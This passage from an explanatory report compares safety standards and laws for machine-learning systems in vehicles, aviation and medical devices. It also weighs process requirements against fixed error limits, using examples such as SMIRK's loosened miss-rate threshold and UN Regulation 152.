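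The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes how the standards were delayed. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The lack of standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

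A quality management standard covers how an organisation runs its processes but doesn't set how many tumours a program may miss. The ISO/IEC 5259 and 25059 standards don't substitute for the missing documents, because following them creates no presumption of compliance. The amendment also obliges the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. For now, medical developers can best prepare by keeping evidence that should satisfy almost any later standard, such as data sources, label audits, test counts by slice and the date each limit was set.

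### The documents compared

| Document | Force in December 2026 | Data | Model | Infrastructure | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Voluntary, often in contracts | Nothing specific to training data | Software process and tests | Confidence in tools | Faults in the vehicle's electronics |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Voluntary, often in contracts | Brief guidance for machine learning | Known and unknown weaknesses | Little | Conditions that trigger them |
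| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary, due for revision | Full lifecycle with safety analysis | Traced requirements, pass and fail criteria | Confidence in training frameworks and tools | Input space, monitoring in the field |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Information only | Link between data and hazards | Properties chosen for each case | Hardware issues | Drift, virtual and physical tests |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Binding only through an authority's acceptance | Managed and verified datasets | Description of the trained model | Proof that the implementation replicates it | Operational design domain |
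| FDA change control plan | Voluntary to propose, binding once authorised | Data for each planned change | Retraining and acceptance tests | Update procedures | Monitoring after release |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, applies from the dates above | Relevant, representative, documented | Appropriate and declared accuracy, robustness | Written agreements with suppliers, under Article 25 | Data suited to the setting of use |

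None of the seven states a maximum miss rate for a trained model.

### Process requirements or fixed limits

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptable. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and the technology changes too fast for that. Each project has to build its own argument that its remaining risk is acceptable.

The earlier examples support this position. The taxiway model is allowed to miss 10% of images because other images and a pilot back it up, whereas a program that judges a single scan has no such backup. Any single limit on misses per image would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. Fixed limits would also have every flaw of the measure they use. The same detector had a precision of 99% on one mix of frames and 49% on another, so a law that required 95% precision would mainly regulate how developers compose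 their test sets. Once a standard includes a number, developers work towards it, even where their own hazard analysis calls for a stricter one.

The case for fixed limits is that a thorough process may not be enough without them. SMIRK's developers followed such a process, yet their written limit of 1% became 3% in the results tables, and their safety case overlooked the construction worker. SMIRK was a research project with no product to sell. A company that would lose a sales season by failing its own limit has a much stronger reason to choose a loose one, and an assessor who sees only that the company followed its process has no fixed figure to judge the results against. Two car makers could therefore both comply with ISO/PAS 8800 while one's car misses a hundred times as many stop signs as the other's.

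Supporters of limits can also point out that safety engineering already uses them across very different products. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, in both brakes and steering. UN Regulation 152 limits how fast a car may hit a pedestrian dummy in emergency braking tests, whether or not the braking software contains a neural network.

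The comparison with hardware is limited. Engineers can estimate how often a chip fails from records of many similar chips, and failures of separate chips are often nearly independent. A model's errors depend on the road and come in clusters, and no affordable test could confirm a rate of one error in 100 million hours. ISO 26262 sets no such rate for software bugs and relies on the development process instead.

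The braking regulation is a better precedent because it sets its limits on the whole car. A missed frame matters more in some cars than in others, but a collision at 20 kilometres per hour means the same in every car. The regulation's weakness is that it relies on few test runs, so a car that passes ten out of ten could still fail a quarter of the time.

No study seems to have compared the accident records of products built under the two approaches, so the choice rests on argument. The objection that limits are arbitrary is convincing for measures of the model, such as miss rate per frame or average precision, but much weaker for harm caused by the finished product. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves toward a limit on such harm by aiming for self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, though someone still has to turn that aim into a rate.

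Regulators could also set rules for evidence without choosing a miss rate. They could require developers to state the unit of every safety limit, meet the limit in each listed slice, show this with 95% confidence, and record the limit before the test. SMIRK's change from 1% to 3% would have broken the last rule unless the team had recorded it beforehand, and the construction worker slice would have broken the second. ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on quantitative targets and choosing thresholds, and it does not prevent an assessor from asking for all four today. A buyer can also require them by contract.
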